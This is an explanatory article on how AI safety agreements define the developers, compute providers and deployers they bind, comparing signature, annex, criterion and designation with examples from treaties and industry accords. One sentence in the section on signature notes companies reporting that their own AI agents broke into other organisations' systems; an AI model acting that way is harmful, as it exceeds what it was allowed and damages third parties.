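# Defining which AI developers, compute providers and deployers an agreement binds

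## Who an agreement can bind

An AI safety agreement is a set of commitments about how to build, supply or use artificial intelligence without causing serious harm. It can be between states, between companies, or between a government and companies. The harms range from fake content and cyberattacks to help with biological weapons and, at the extreme, systems that people can no longer control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists the reasons researchers give for acting across borders: the supply chain for AI chips is global, so checking compliance requires help from several countries; the harms cross borders; and states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety.

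An agreement has to specify its covered parties, which are the states, companies or other bodies that owe duties under it. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), designing regulation is almost entirely a matter of deciding which duties each entity should have, so that its burden is in proportion to the risk it creates.

### Developers, compute providers and deployers

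The AI models at issue are programs whose behaviour comes from training. A computer works through huge amounts of data and adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until the output is good enough. A developer is a company that trains such a model or has one trained for it. Training takes specialised chips in large data centres, and a compute provider is a company that owns those chips and data centres or rents them out. A deployer is a company or public body that uses a model in its own work or product. There is often a modifier between the developer and the deployer, a company that trains somebody else's model further for a narrower purpose, which engineers call fine-tuning.

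Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that putting every duty on one of these parties makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. The developer understands the model's limits and known failure modes, but not what customers will do with it. The firms that adapt the model are often smaller and technically weaker, yet they shape it for the settings where harm occurs. The business that uses the product knows best how it uses it, but may never hear of faults that a party further up the chain has found, often because that party treats them as a commercial secret. Some risks come from how components interact, and nobody knows about them until the product is running.

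An agreement that uses the word "deployer" without defining it can put a duty on the wrong company, because sources use the word differently. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines both "provider" and "deployer", and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reproduces the definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for payment or free. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the intermediate firm that adapts the model, and call the Act's deployer the "user". A hospital that buys a finished AI product is therefore a deployer in EU law and a user in their paper. Soon after quoting both definitions, the *Primer* itself describes deployers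 as the people who design, code, train and sell AI systems, which is the provider's work under the Act.

Developer, compute provider and deployer are roles defined by what a company does, so one company can hold several, and Google holds all three. It designs its own AI chips, known as TPUs, trains its Gemini models on them and builds Gemini into Search and YouTube, as the Brazilian magazine Exame described in *O plano de US$ 200 bilhões do Google* (2026). It also sells computing through its cloud business and is to supply more than $150 billion of chips to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

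That last arrangement also splits one role among several companies. According to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, Google sells the chips to the semiconductor company Broadcom. A financing vehicle then buys them with outside investors' money and leases them to Anthropic. The first deal covers about one million chips for $35 billion. Crypto-mining companies provide data centres and electricity. A duty on "the compute provider" could fall on Google, on the vehicle that owns the chips or on the company that owns the data centre, so the drafters have to specify which.

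Roles can also pass from one company to another. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites Article 25(2) of the AI Act, under which a company becomes the legal provider of someone else's system if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one.

### Six invented firms

The six firms below are invented to illustrate the drafter's choices. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model; 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and is used to add up the capacity of different chips. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so others can download and alter it.

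| Firm | What it does | Training compute | Annual revenue | Yearly spending on AI R&D | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Trains models | 3×10^26 | $4 billion | $6 billion | Developer |
| B | Trains models | 6×10^25 | $300 million | $1.2 billion | Developer |
| C | Trains models; Firm A owns 40% of it | 1.5×10^26 | None | $0.8 billion | Developer |
| D | Rents out 100,000 H100-equivalents | None | – | – | Compute provider |
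| E | Fine-tunes Firm A's open-weight model and sells the result | 4×10^25 (fine-tuning) | – | – | Modifier and deployer |
| F | Hospital group that uses Firm E's product | – | – | – | Deployer |

### The force of a treaty, a contract, a pledge and a statute

Treaty law starts from consent. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a "party" is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Article 26 obliges parties to perform the treaty in good faith. Under Article 34 a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent, and Article 35 adds that an outside state takes on an obligation only by accepting it expressly and in writing. (A treaty rule can still come to bind outsiders if it hardens into international custom.)

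Companies do not appear in these articles. Firm A can have its headquarters in a state that has joined an AI treaty and still owe nothing under the treaty itself. The duty normally reaches it by a chain:

1. The state consents, by ratifying the treaty or by accession, which means joining after others have first signed, and the treaty enters into force for it.
2. The treaty obliges the state to see to something, for instance that companies report every training run above 10^26 operations.
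3. The state writes that duty into its own law, along with a definition of who must report.
4. Firm A meets the definition and owes the report to a national authority, which can act against it if the report never comes.

Courts in some countries apply certain treaty provisions directly, but a duty as detailed as this one would usually need its own legislation, which makes the third step the weak one. If the legislature never passes the act, the other parties have a grievance against the state, which cannot use its internal law as an excuse (Article 27), but Firm A still owes nothing. A treaty binds a state for its whole territory unless the parties intended otherwise (Article 29), so a party cannot simply leave out the province where the data centres are. If Firm B trains its models in a state that never joined, that state has no duty under the treaty to regulate it.

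Timing can also leave a gap. Unless a treaty shows a different intention, Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides that it does not bind a state in relation to acts that took place before it entered into force for that state. A treaty about the act of training would probably miss the run that Firm A has already finished, but one that regulated holding or using a powerful model could still cover the model that run produced.

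A contract generally binds only those who enter it. Suppose Firm D's rental terms require customers to disclose large training runs. Firm D can enforce that requirement against Firm B if Firm B is a customer, but not against Firm C, which rents elsewhere.

A voluntary pledge is weaker still, because by itself it can't be enforced in court. Scholefield and colleagues note that many current international initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles, and that researchers who find this insufficient have proposed binding agreements. Some treaties already exist, including the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI.

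A statute binds anyone who meets its terms within its jurisdiction, whether or not they agree to it. The EU's AI Act works this way, as does California's SB 53 for developers of the largest models. Unlike a firm that has read and signed a contract, a firm under a statute may have to work out from the wording alone whether the law applies to it, so the definition of the covered party is especially important.

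### Signature, annex, criterion, designation

A text can identify its parties in four ways, and drafters often combine them.

Signature is the simplest basis for binding a firm because it is clear who signed. A signatory owes the duties whatever its size or activity. Six technology executives signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, while the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Signature doesn't settle whether anyone else is bound, or which affiliated firms count as part of the signatory. If Firm A signs, it is unclear whether Firm C, in which it holds 40%, has any duty.

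A named annex is a list attached to the agreement. An AI treaty might list "Firm A, Firm B" in an annex and oblige the states where those firms operate to regulate them. For the reasons above, the annex would not bind the firms directly, but it would identify the firms each state must regulate. Such a list is hard to keep current. For purposes of interpretation, the United Nations convention counts annexes as part of a treaty's text, and under Article 40 an amendment does not bind an existing party that declines to join it. So unless the treaty sets up an easier procedure, adding Firm C could leave some states bound to regulate it and others not. A merger or a change of name could also make it unclear whether an entry still refers to any firm.

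A criterion is a test that covers whoever meets it. Such tests are common outside AI. Bommasani and colleagues mention that the Federal Reserve applies closer scrutiny to US banks with at least $250 billion in assets, and that the EU applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there. For AI, the usual measure is training compute. Executive Order 14110, issued by President Biden in 2023 and since rescinded, used a provisional test of more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The general test would cover Firms A and C but not Firm B. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would also cover Firm B, and perhaps Firm E, depending on whether fine-tuning counts as training.

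A criterion can cover new firms without naming them, but proposals differ widely on where to set it. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold spread. It also matters who applies the criterion. Bommasani and colleagues cite an AI rule in New York to warn that letting firms alone decide whether a law covers them can lead to widespread "null compliance". If a firm files nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it broke the rule or decided that the rule didn't apply to it.

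*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares definitions that a legislature enacts with those that an agency issues under powers the legislature has given it. Agencies have more technical expertise and can revise the figures in a definition faster, but a statutory definition has more democratic legitimacy and gives a court fewer grounds to strike it down. Many regimes use both, with a broad definition in the statute and a detailed one in the agency's rules.

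Designation is a decision by an authority that a particular company is covered. The closest working example is in the AI Act, although there the decision applies to a model and the duties fall on its provider. The European Commission can decide that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It considers factors such as the number of parameters, the size of the data set, test results and the number of users. Compute above 10^25 operations is enough for a model to be covered, but the Commission can also designate models below that figure.

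Designation can cover cases that a formula would miss, but a firm may not know whether it is bound until the decision is made. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it learns how many people use a model only after release. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that it is hard to require a company to handle training data carefully if it learns only after deployment that the rule applies to it.

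### Leaving out the wrong firm, or covering it

Any definition of the parties an agreement binds can be what lawyers call underinclusive, leaving out a party that matters, or overinclusive, covering one that does not.

A small change in wording can move the risk from one error to the other, as two versions of California's SB 1047 show. *Legal Considerations* sets out the history of the bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The May 2024 version covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, *or* enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version dropped the performance test and required more than 10^26 operations *and* a training cost above $100 million.

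If better algorithms let Firm B achieve with 6×10^25 operations what took 10^26 in 2024, only the May text covers Firm B. If computing becomes so cheap that Firm C's run of 1.5×10^26 operations would cost $90 million, the final text no longer covers a developer in Firm C's position. That is welcome if models of that size have become common and harmless, but otherwise it leaves a serious gap.

A test based on the company as a whole can miss companies that an agreement should bind and also cover ones that it shouldn't. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule based on something like head count could miss small companies with influential models, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, while covering large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A revenue test of $500 million would cover only one of the developers, Firm A. It would miss Firm C, whose model took more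 than 10^26 operations to train, because Firm C sells nothing. It would also cover Firm F, the hospital group, if its patient fees were high enough, even though Firm F has never trained a model.

*Legal Considerations* expects that when a rule is vague, firms unsure whether it applies to them will either comply needlessly or break it unintentionally. The authority will probably hear early from companies that a rule covers by mistake, because they have every reason to complain. Companies left out by mistake have no such reason, so the authority may learn of the gap only if it goes looking, or after an accident. This is a reason to pair any fixed criterion with some power to designate companies, even though firms near the line would then be less certain whether they are covered.

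## Binding companies by signature

Drafters who rely on signatures still have to specify which legal entity signed, which of its activities carry duties, and how other companies can join later. Recent AI pledges contain little detail on these points. Contracts in finance and the clothing trade contain more, and an AI agreement could borrow from them.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

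The companies that joined the Accord were drawn from the guests at a White House lunch on 29 September 2026. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta got the idea while talking to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president. He discussed principles with Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia and sent round a draft before the lunch. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that nearly two dozen executives attended. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed.

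Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were at the lunch but did not sign. Both companies train models and run very large cloud businesses, so a definition based on roles would probably have covered them as both developers and compute providers. Both companies had signed a White House pledge in 2023, and CMSWire's *Biden Bags Big Seven* lists them among its first seven members. Zuckerberg nonetheless described the 2026 signers as the leaders of every major American lab.

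The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. The accord calls for controls at "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones, but the promise it contains is that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Companies that train such models but did not sign are therefore covered by the call for controls but have not promised to adopt them. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), likewise notes that the controls do not appear to apply to the wider industry.

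The word "and" in "training and deploying" also affects which companies are bound. Firm A does both. Firm C has trained a large model but sells nothing, and if it keeps that model for internal research, on a literal reading it trains without deploying. Changing the phrase to "training or deploying" would bring in Firm C, but it might also bring in Firm F, the hospital group, which only uses a product built on Firm A's model. No press account of the Accord mentions a compute threshold or other definition of "frontier" that would help decide such cases.

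Nvidia fits this wording awkwardly. It is best known for designing and selling chips, an activity the Accord does not address. It does train and publish models of its own, under the name Nemotron, so it has something to which the duties can attach, at least if those models count as frontier. The four layers of control in the Accord all concern a company's own models:

- internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
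- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

Nvidia has great influence over the supply of computing power, but the commitments it signed cover only its much smaller business as a developer. They don't address who may buy chips or what buyers train on them.

It is also unclear which legal entities the executives spoke for. Hindustan Times lists Sundar Pichai as chief executive of Google, while Eastland lists him as chief executive of Google's parent, Alphabet. A contract would avoid this ambiguity by naming a registered company.

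Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Signing could still carry legal risk. US law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that rule, has for years pursued companies that broke their own published privacy policies. It could try to do the same to companies that break a published safety promise. Baker Botts reports that the FTC is already investigating several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. A signatory that ignores the Accord therefore runs a risk that non-signatories do not, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to advise against signing.

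The original text had no timetable. On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, and the White House announced dates, which CNA (2026) reported:

| Date | What the companies are to have done |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety; announced a process for putting internal controls in place |
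| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place; held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The commitments differ in strength. The companies "agreed" to hire an auditor and "committed" to minimum standards, but they only "will aim" to have the board committee meet. The White House drew no distinction between Nvidia and the others, which suggests that it considers every signatory bound by the full set of duties. The same six companies attended, with xAI now listed as SpaceX, so no new company had visibly joined in two months. If Microsoft signed in March 2027, it would be unclear from the reported text whether it had already missed two deadlines.

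### Seoul, the EU code and pledges without a list

The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, had a wider membership. The copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) opens with the names of sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The text has no clause on joining, but four more companies later joined, among them Nvidia and the Chinese developer MiniMax. A pledge that governments announce and keep on a web page can add members without formalities, but an outsider cannot know in advance who decides whether to accept a new one.

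Unlike the Accord, the Seoul text defines what it covers. Frontier AI means highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and every mention of a model in the commitments refers to one of these. The threshold therefore rises as the most advanced models improve. Suppose Firm B signed in 2024 with a model as good as any, but by 2026 its rivals' models were far more capable. Read literally, the commitments would no longer apply to any of Firm B's models, even if its newest was much more dangerous than the one it had in 2024. A company that never had a leading model could sign and take on little beyond publishing a safety framework, which the text asks of all signatories by the next summit, in France.

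The European Union's AI Act already binds companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. By signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, these companies gain a recognised way to show that they comply. Of the code's three chapters, those on transparency and copyright are for all such companies, while the one on safety and security is only for those whose models pose systemic risk. A company joins by sending a signed form to the European Commission, which publishes the names of signatories.

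In August 2025 the Commission listed about two dozen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and several very small firms. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Both companies are still bound by the Act. xAI has to show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright, and Meta has to do so for all the rules the code covers. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, whether or not they had signed.

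A company that refuses the code therefore loses a convenient way to prove compliance, whereas refusing the Accord has no legal consequence. Firm B must comply if it offers its model in Europe, but it can choose to prove compliance through the code or by its own method.

Pledges that companies make separately are the loosest form of commitment. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down together, and he committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day that independent evaluators with "employee-like access" were a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same (post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*, 2026). These pledges have no common text or list of members, so a third company could join, or either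 of the two could leave, just by announcing it.

These pledges commit companies to more than the Accord does, although their form is looser. The Accord requires an external auditor or evaluator without saying how much that person may see, while the pledges specify access like an employee's. In *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety judges that the Accord's commitments do not appear to go much further than what leading companies had already promised. Perhaps fewer than six executives would have signed the Accord if its wording had been stricter.

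### Adherence letters, joinder clauses and listed factories

Banks have long needed to change thousands of contracts at once. Most privately negotiated derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something like an interest rate, use a standard agreement from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body. Each of these agreements is between two firms. When the law or the market changes, ISDA publishes a protocol, which is a fixed text that amends them all:

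1. A firm that accepts the protocol sends ISDA an adherence letter in a standard form.
2. ISDA publishes the fact that the firm has adhered.
3. If two firms have both adhered, the protocol amends the existing contracts of the relevant type between them.
4. If only one has adhered, their contracts stay as they were.

A protocol saves a great deal of negotiation. A thousand firms that all trade with one another form 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs, and without a protocol each pair would need its own amendment. With a protocol, a thousand letters are enough. Firms cannot use their letters to add conditions beyond the choices the protocol offers, so everyone who adheres knows what everyone else has accepted.

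The fixed text and the one-page letter would be useful for an AI agreement. The rule about pairs is less suitable. It suits banks because each bank is concerned with its own counterparties, but a duty to test a dangerous model protects the public, so it should apply to Firm A regardless of what Firm B has signed.

A joinder clause obliges an existing party to bring in newcomers. A shareholders' agreement, for example, may forbid shareholders to sell their shares to anyone who has not signed a joinder, a short document in which the buyer takes on the same obligations. Lenders use similar clauses to make a borrower's new subsidiaries guarantee its loan. In an AI agreement, Firm D could promise to rent large amounts of computing only to developers that have signed a joinder. To rent that much computing from Firm D, Firm C would have to join, even if it wasn't convinced that the agreement was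 a good idea.

Clothing brands have signed a safety contract covering factories that were not parties to it. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Brands and two global union federations then signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, which more than 200 brands eventually joined. Each brand had to disclose its suppliers for a published list and require them to accept inspections and repairs. If a factory still refused after a series of warnings, the brand had to stop buying from it.

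The unions also had a reason to enforce that contract, and they could take a brand to arbitration. In 2016 they brought two cases over brands' alleged failure to get factories repaired in time. Both were settled, one for $2.3 million. The White House Accord has no equivalent enforcer. The companies made their promises to one another and to the public, and President Trump, who also signed, has named no remedy. He said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

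| Arrangement | Who signed | Roles | How it words its scope | How others join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Developers; Google is also a compute provider and Nvidia sells chips | Companies "training and deploying frontier models" | No procedure reported |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 organisations at first, 20 later | Mostly developers; some are also compute providers | Models that match or exceed the most advanced | No clause, but four joined later |
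| EU code of practice, 2025 | About two dozen companies, plus xAI for one chapter | Developers | General-purpose models; one chapter only for systemic risk | Signed form to the Commission |
| Evaluator pledges, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Developers | Each company's own models | By making the same announcement |
| ISDA protocols | Often thousands of banks, funds and companies | Parties to derivatives contracts | Existing contracts of a stated type between two adherents | Adherence letter |
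| Bangladesh Accord, 2013 | More than 200 brands and two union federations | Buyers; their suppliers are listed but are not parties | Factories that supply the brands | By signing the same text |

### An accession clause for Firms A and D

The clause below uses the fixed letter from ISDA's protocols and adds a declaration of roles, because the members include both developers and compute providers. "Secretariat" means whichever office keeps the agreement's records.

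> 1. Any company that is a Developer or a Compute provider may accede by sending the Secretariat the letter in Annex 1. Existing parties have no veto.
> 2. The letter names the acceding legal entity, any affiliates acceding with it, and every role each of them holds. It may not add conditions.
> 3. A Developer owes the duties in Part II and a Compute provider those in Part III. A company with both roles owes both sets. A party that takes on a new role must tell the Secretariat within 30 days and owes the duties of that role from the day the role begins.
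> 4. Accession takes effect 30 days after the Secretariat receives the letter. Earlier decisions of the parties bind the new party. If a deadline in such a decision has passed or falls within 90 days of accession, the new party has 90 days from accession to comply.
> 5. A party may withdraw on twelve months' written notice.

Firm A would sign its letter as a "Developer". The letter would bind Firm A but not the part-owned Firm C, unless it listed Firm C and someone with authority to bind Firm C also signed. Firm D would sign its letter as a "Compute provider" and owe duties about the chips it rents out. If Firm D had signed the White House Accord instead, it would have had no duties, since it trains no models. If Firm D later began training models, paragraph 3 would give it a developer's duties without a new negotiation.

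Under paragraph 4, a company that acceded in March 2027 would have 90 days from accession to hire its auditor, so it would not be in breach of the December milestones when it joined. The notice period in paragraph 5 stops a party from leaving just before an awkward inspection, although a long one may discourage companies from joining. The twelve-month period is a guess at a tolerable compromise.

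### Companies that will not sign

An obvious objection is that signature binds only companies willing to sign, and the record supports this. Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the Accord, and Meta stayed out of the EU code. In 2013 Walmart and Gap declined to join the Bangladesh contract and helped set up a rival scheme with weaker obligations. The companies that refuse may also be the ones that most need rules. Firm A has customers and a reputation, so it gains something from a public pledge. Firm C sells nothing and has less to gain from looking responsible, yet its model took more computing than Firm B's.

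Some companies are left out because they were not invited. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US government met the leading AI companies about a voluntary framework for frontier models and kept its contents private, and that smaller developers were unhappy about it. Foreign companies may be outside for political reasons. Amodei wrote in an essay of widening the American lead over China, and the state newspaper China Daily then compared his proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

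Defenders of binding companies by signature can argue that it is fast. The White House Accord went from dinner conversation to signed text in days, while the AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force. When companies are reporting that their own AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems, a modest promise now may be worth more than a better one later. The Accord also acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify" its steps into law. One drawback of this speed was that the companies signed a text without dates and then needed two months to add some.

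A stronger reply is that others can make signing a condition of something the company wants. A government can refuse to buy AI products from companies that haven't signed, and Firm F can tell Firm E that it will renew its contract only if Firm E signs. Neither condition would affect a company without customers, such as Firm C. But Firm C needs chips, so a condition on access to computing would affect it if enough of the companies that rent out chips imposed one.

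A government can use its purchasing power to make a company drop a safety pledge as well as adopt one. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted contract terms that allowed "any lawful use" of Anthropic's models. Anthropic insisted on keeping its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal court then blocked the designation, according to a commentary from Fudan University. Courts may limit how much pressure a government can apply for either purpose.

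On balance, signature works well for getting a few well-known companies started but does not cover an industry well. Conditions on purchasing and access extend its reach considerably, but only to companies that depend on a buyer or supplier willing to impose them.

### When rivals decide who is in

Agreements between companies, unlike treaties between states, must comply with competition law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the antitrust laws (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would give subscribers less for their money. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk and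 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared.

The suit shows that having no membership list is little protection, because the plaintiffs made one from the people who had replied. Under US law, similar behavior among rivals is not by itself an agreement, so the plaintiffs will have to show more than four similar opinions. ETV Bharat reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety reasons, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. CBS News, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, quotes their central claim, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

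Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. The White House Accord, signed eleven days after the suit, says that the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Center for AI Safety suggests that this sentence could be the most important in the document if it works as the waiver. That seems optimistic, because a president's signature on a voluntary pledge does not amend the Sherman Act. Even if federal agencies chose not to object to the meetings, private plaintiffs could still sue.

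A closed membership raises a separate antitrust risk, because companies already inside can use it to shut out a competitor. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that the Associated Press, a news service owned by its member newspapers, broke the Sherman Act with rules that made it much harder for competitors of existing members to join. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court added that excluding a company from a joint body is not automatically illegal. Much depends on whether the body has market power or controls something that companies need to compete.

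On that test, a pledge that only imposes duties on its members carries a small risk, since an outsider loses little by being kept out. The risk grows as membership becomes more valuable, for instance because signatories share warnings about attacks or only they can sell to the government. Those benefits would also attract reluctant companies. Baker Botts reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has already warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as an anti-competitive "moat". Ferguson is also a vice chair of the White House's task force on super intelligence.

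Open membership removes much of the antitrust risk. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors similarly treat industry standards as normally harmless if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, adoption is voluntary and access to the standard is fair. The draft clause therefore lets any developer or compute provider join on the same terms and gives existing parties no veto. If an existing party could block a smaller rival, a court would have reason to ask whether safety was the motive.

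The conditions on access need the same care. Firm D may decide on its own to rent chips only to signatories. But if Firm D and its competitors agreed to turn away non-signatories, Firm C could call it a boycott. The companies would be safer if a law or a regulator had imposed the condition on all of them.

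## Binding states, and companies through them

A treaty can put the same duty on every company in a state, including companies that would never have signed a pledge, provided the state passes the necessary law. Drafters have to decide which states the treaty needs, what each state must require of its companies, and whether the state's own laboratories face the same limits. Three arms-control treaties differ on these points, and their records are long enough to judge.

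### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, divides states into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that test. These five may keep their weapons but must not pass them on, and they promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Every other party renounces nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

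The definition is worded as a criterion, but it works as a closed list because the date had passed when the treaty opened. A state that builds a bomb today gains no legal status from it. This removed one motive for building a bomb, and about 190 states have joined. South Africa, which had secretly built six weapons, dismantled them and joined in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

The date also fixed a hierarchy that some states never accepted. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and still refuses to join a treaty it calls discriminatory. Pakistan and Israel stayed out too. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The parties have no practical way to admit India on other terms, because any amendment needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states.

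An AI treaty could copy the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date by giving special rights to states where someone had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations before a set date. Negotiators would have to propose a date that had already passed, or states would race to qualify. Even then, the distinction would become outdated faster than the nuclear one, because leading AI models become ordinary within a few years.

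The NPT reaches companies through the nuclear material they hold. A non-nuclear-weapon state must accept inspections of all nuclear material in peaceful use on its territory or under its control anywhere. This means a private power company and a state utility get the same treatment, and nobody has to keep a list of companies up to date.

### The test-ban treaty's 44 named states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its Annex 2 names 44 states, and the treaty cannot enter into force until 180 days after all of them have ratified it. The negotiators chose states that had taken part in the 1996 talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. The list included India, Pakistan and Israel, which the NPT did not bind, and ensured that no state would give up testing while a capable rival stayed free to test.

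Almost three decades later the treaty was still not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, leaving 35 of the 44 required ratifications. More than 130 other states have ratified, but they don't count toward the 44. India had objected during the talks that the clause pressured it to accept a treaty it had already rejected, so the negotiators knew they were giving a veto to a state likely to use it. States that have ratified may hold conferences to speed up entry into force, but the treaty does not let them waive the requirement.

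The treaty has still achieved a good deal. Its signatories set up a preparatory commission, which built a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. No other state announced a test between 1999 and 2025. However, a state that suspects a small hidden explosion cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

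### Declared plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention required ratification by any 65 states to enter into force. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997, four days after the United States ratified it. American chemical companies had lobbied for ratification, partly because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with states outside it. The Senate also faced a deadline, because the convention was about to take effect with or without the United States.

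Chemical weapons resemble AI in one useful respect: private companies make the ingredients for ordinary purposes. The convention sorts chemicals into schedules by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. A state must declare a plant to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, if the plant exceeds a set quantity in a year:

- for chemicals in Schedule 2, which have some industrial uses, 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne produced, processed or consumed, depending on the chemical;
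- for chemicals in Schedule 3, which industry uses in bulk, 30 tonnes produced;
- for most other organic chemicals, 200 tonnes produced, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

A company that exceeds one of these quantities reports to a national authority, which passes the declaration to the OPCW, whose inspectors may then visit. The thresholds determine only who has to report. The ban has no minimum quantity and covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, even if it isn't listed on a schedule. Article VII requires each state to make the prohibited acts a crime for people and companies on its territory, and for its nationals abroad.

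That separation mattered in 2018, when attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a nerve agent that the schedules did not yet list. The convention already prohibited its use, and the parties added the Novichok family to the schedules the following year. An AI treaty could likewise use a compute threshold to decide who reports, and word the prohibition more broadly so that it also covers a dangerous model trained just below the threshold.

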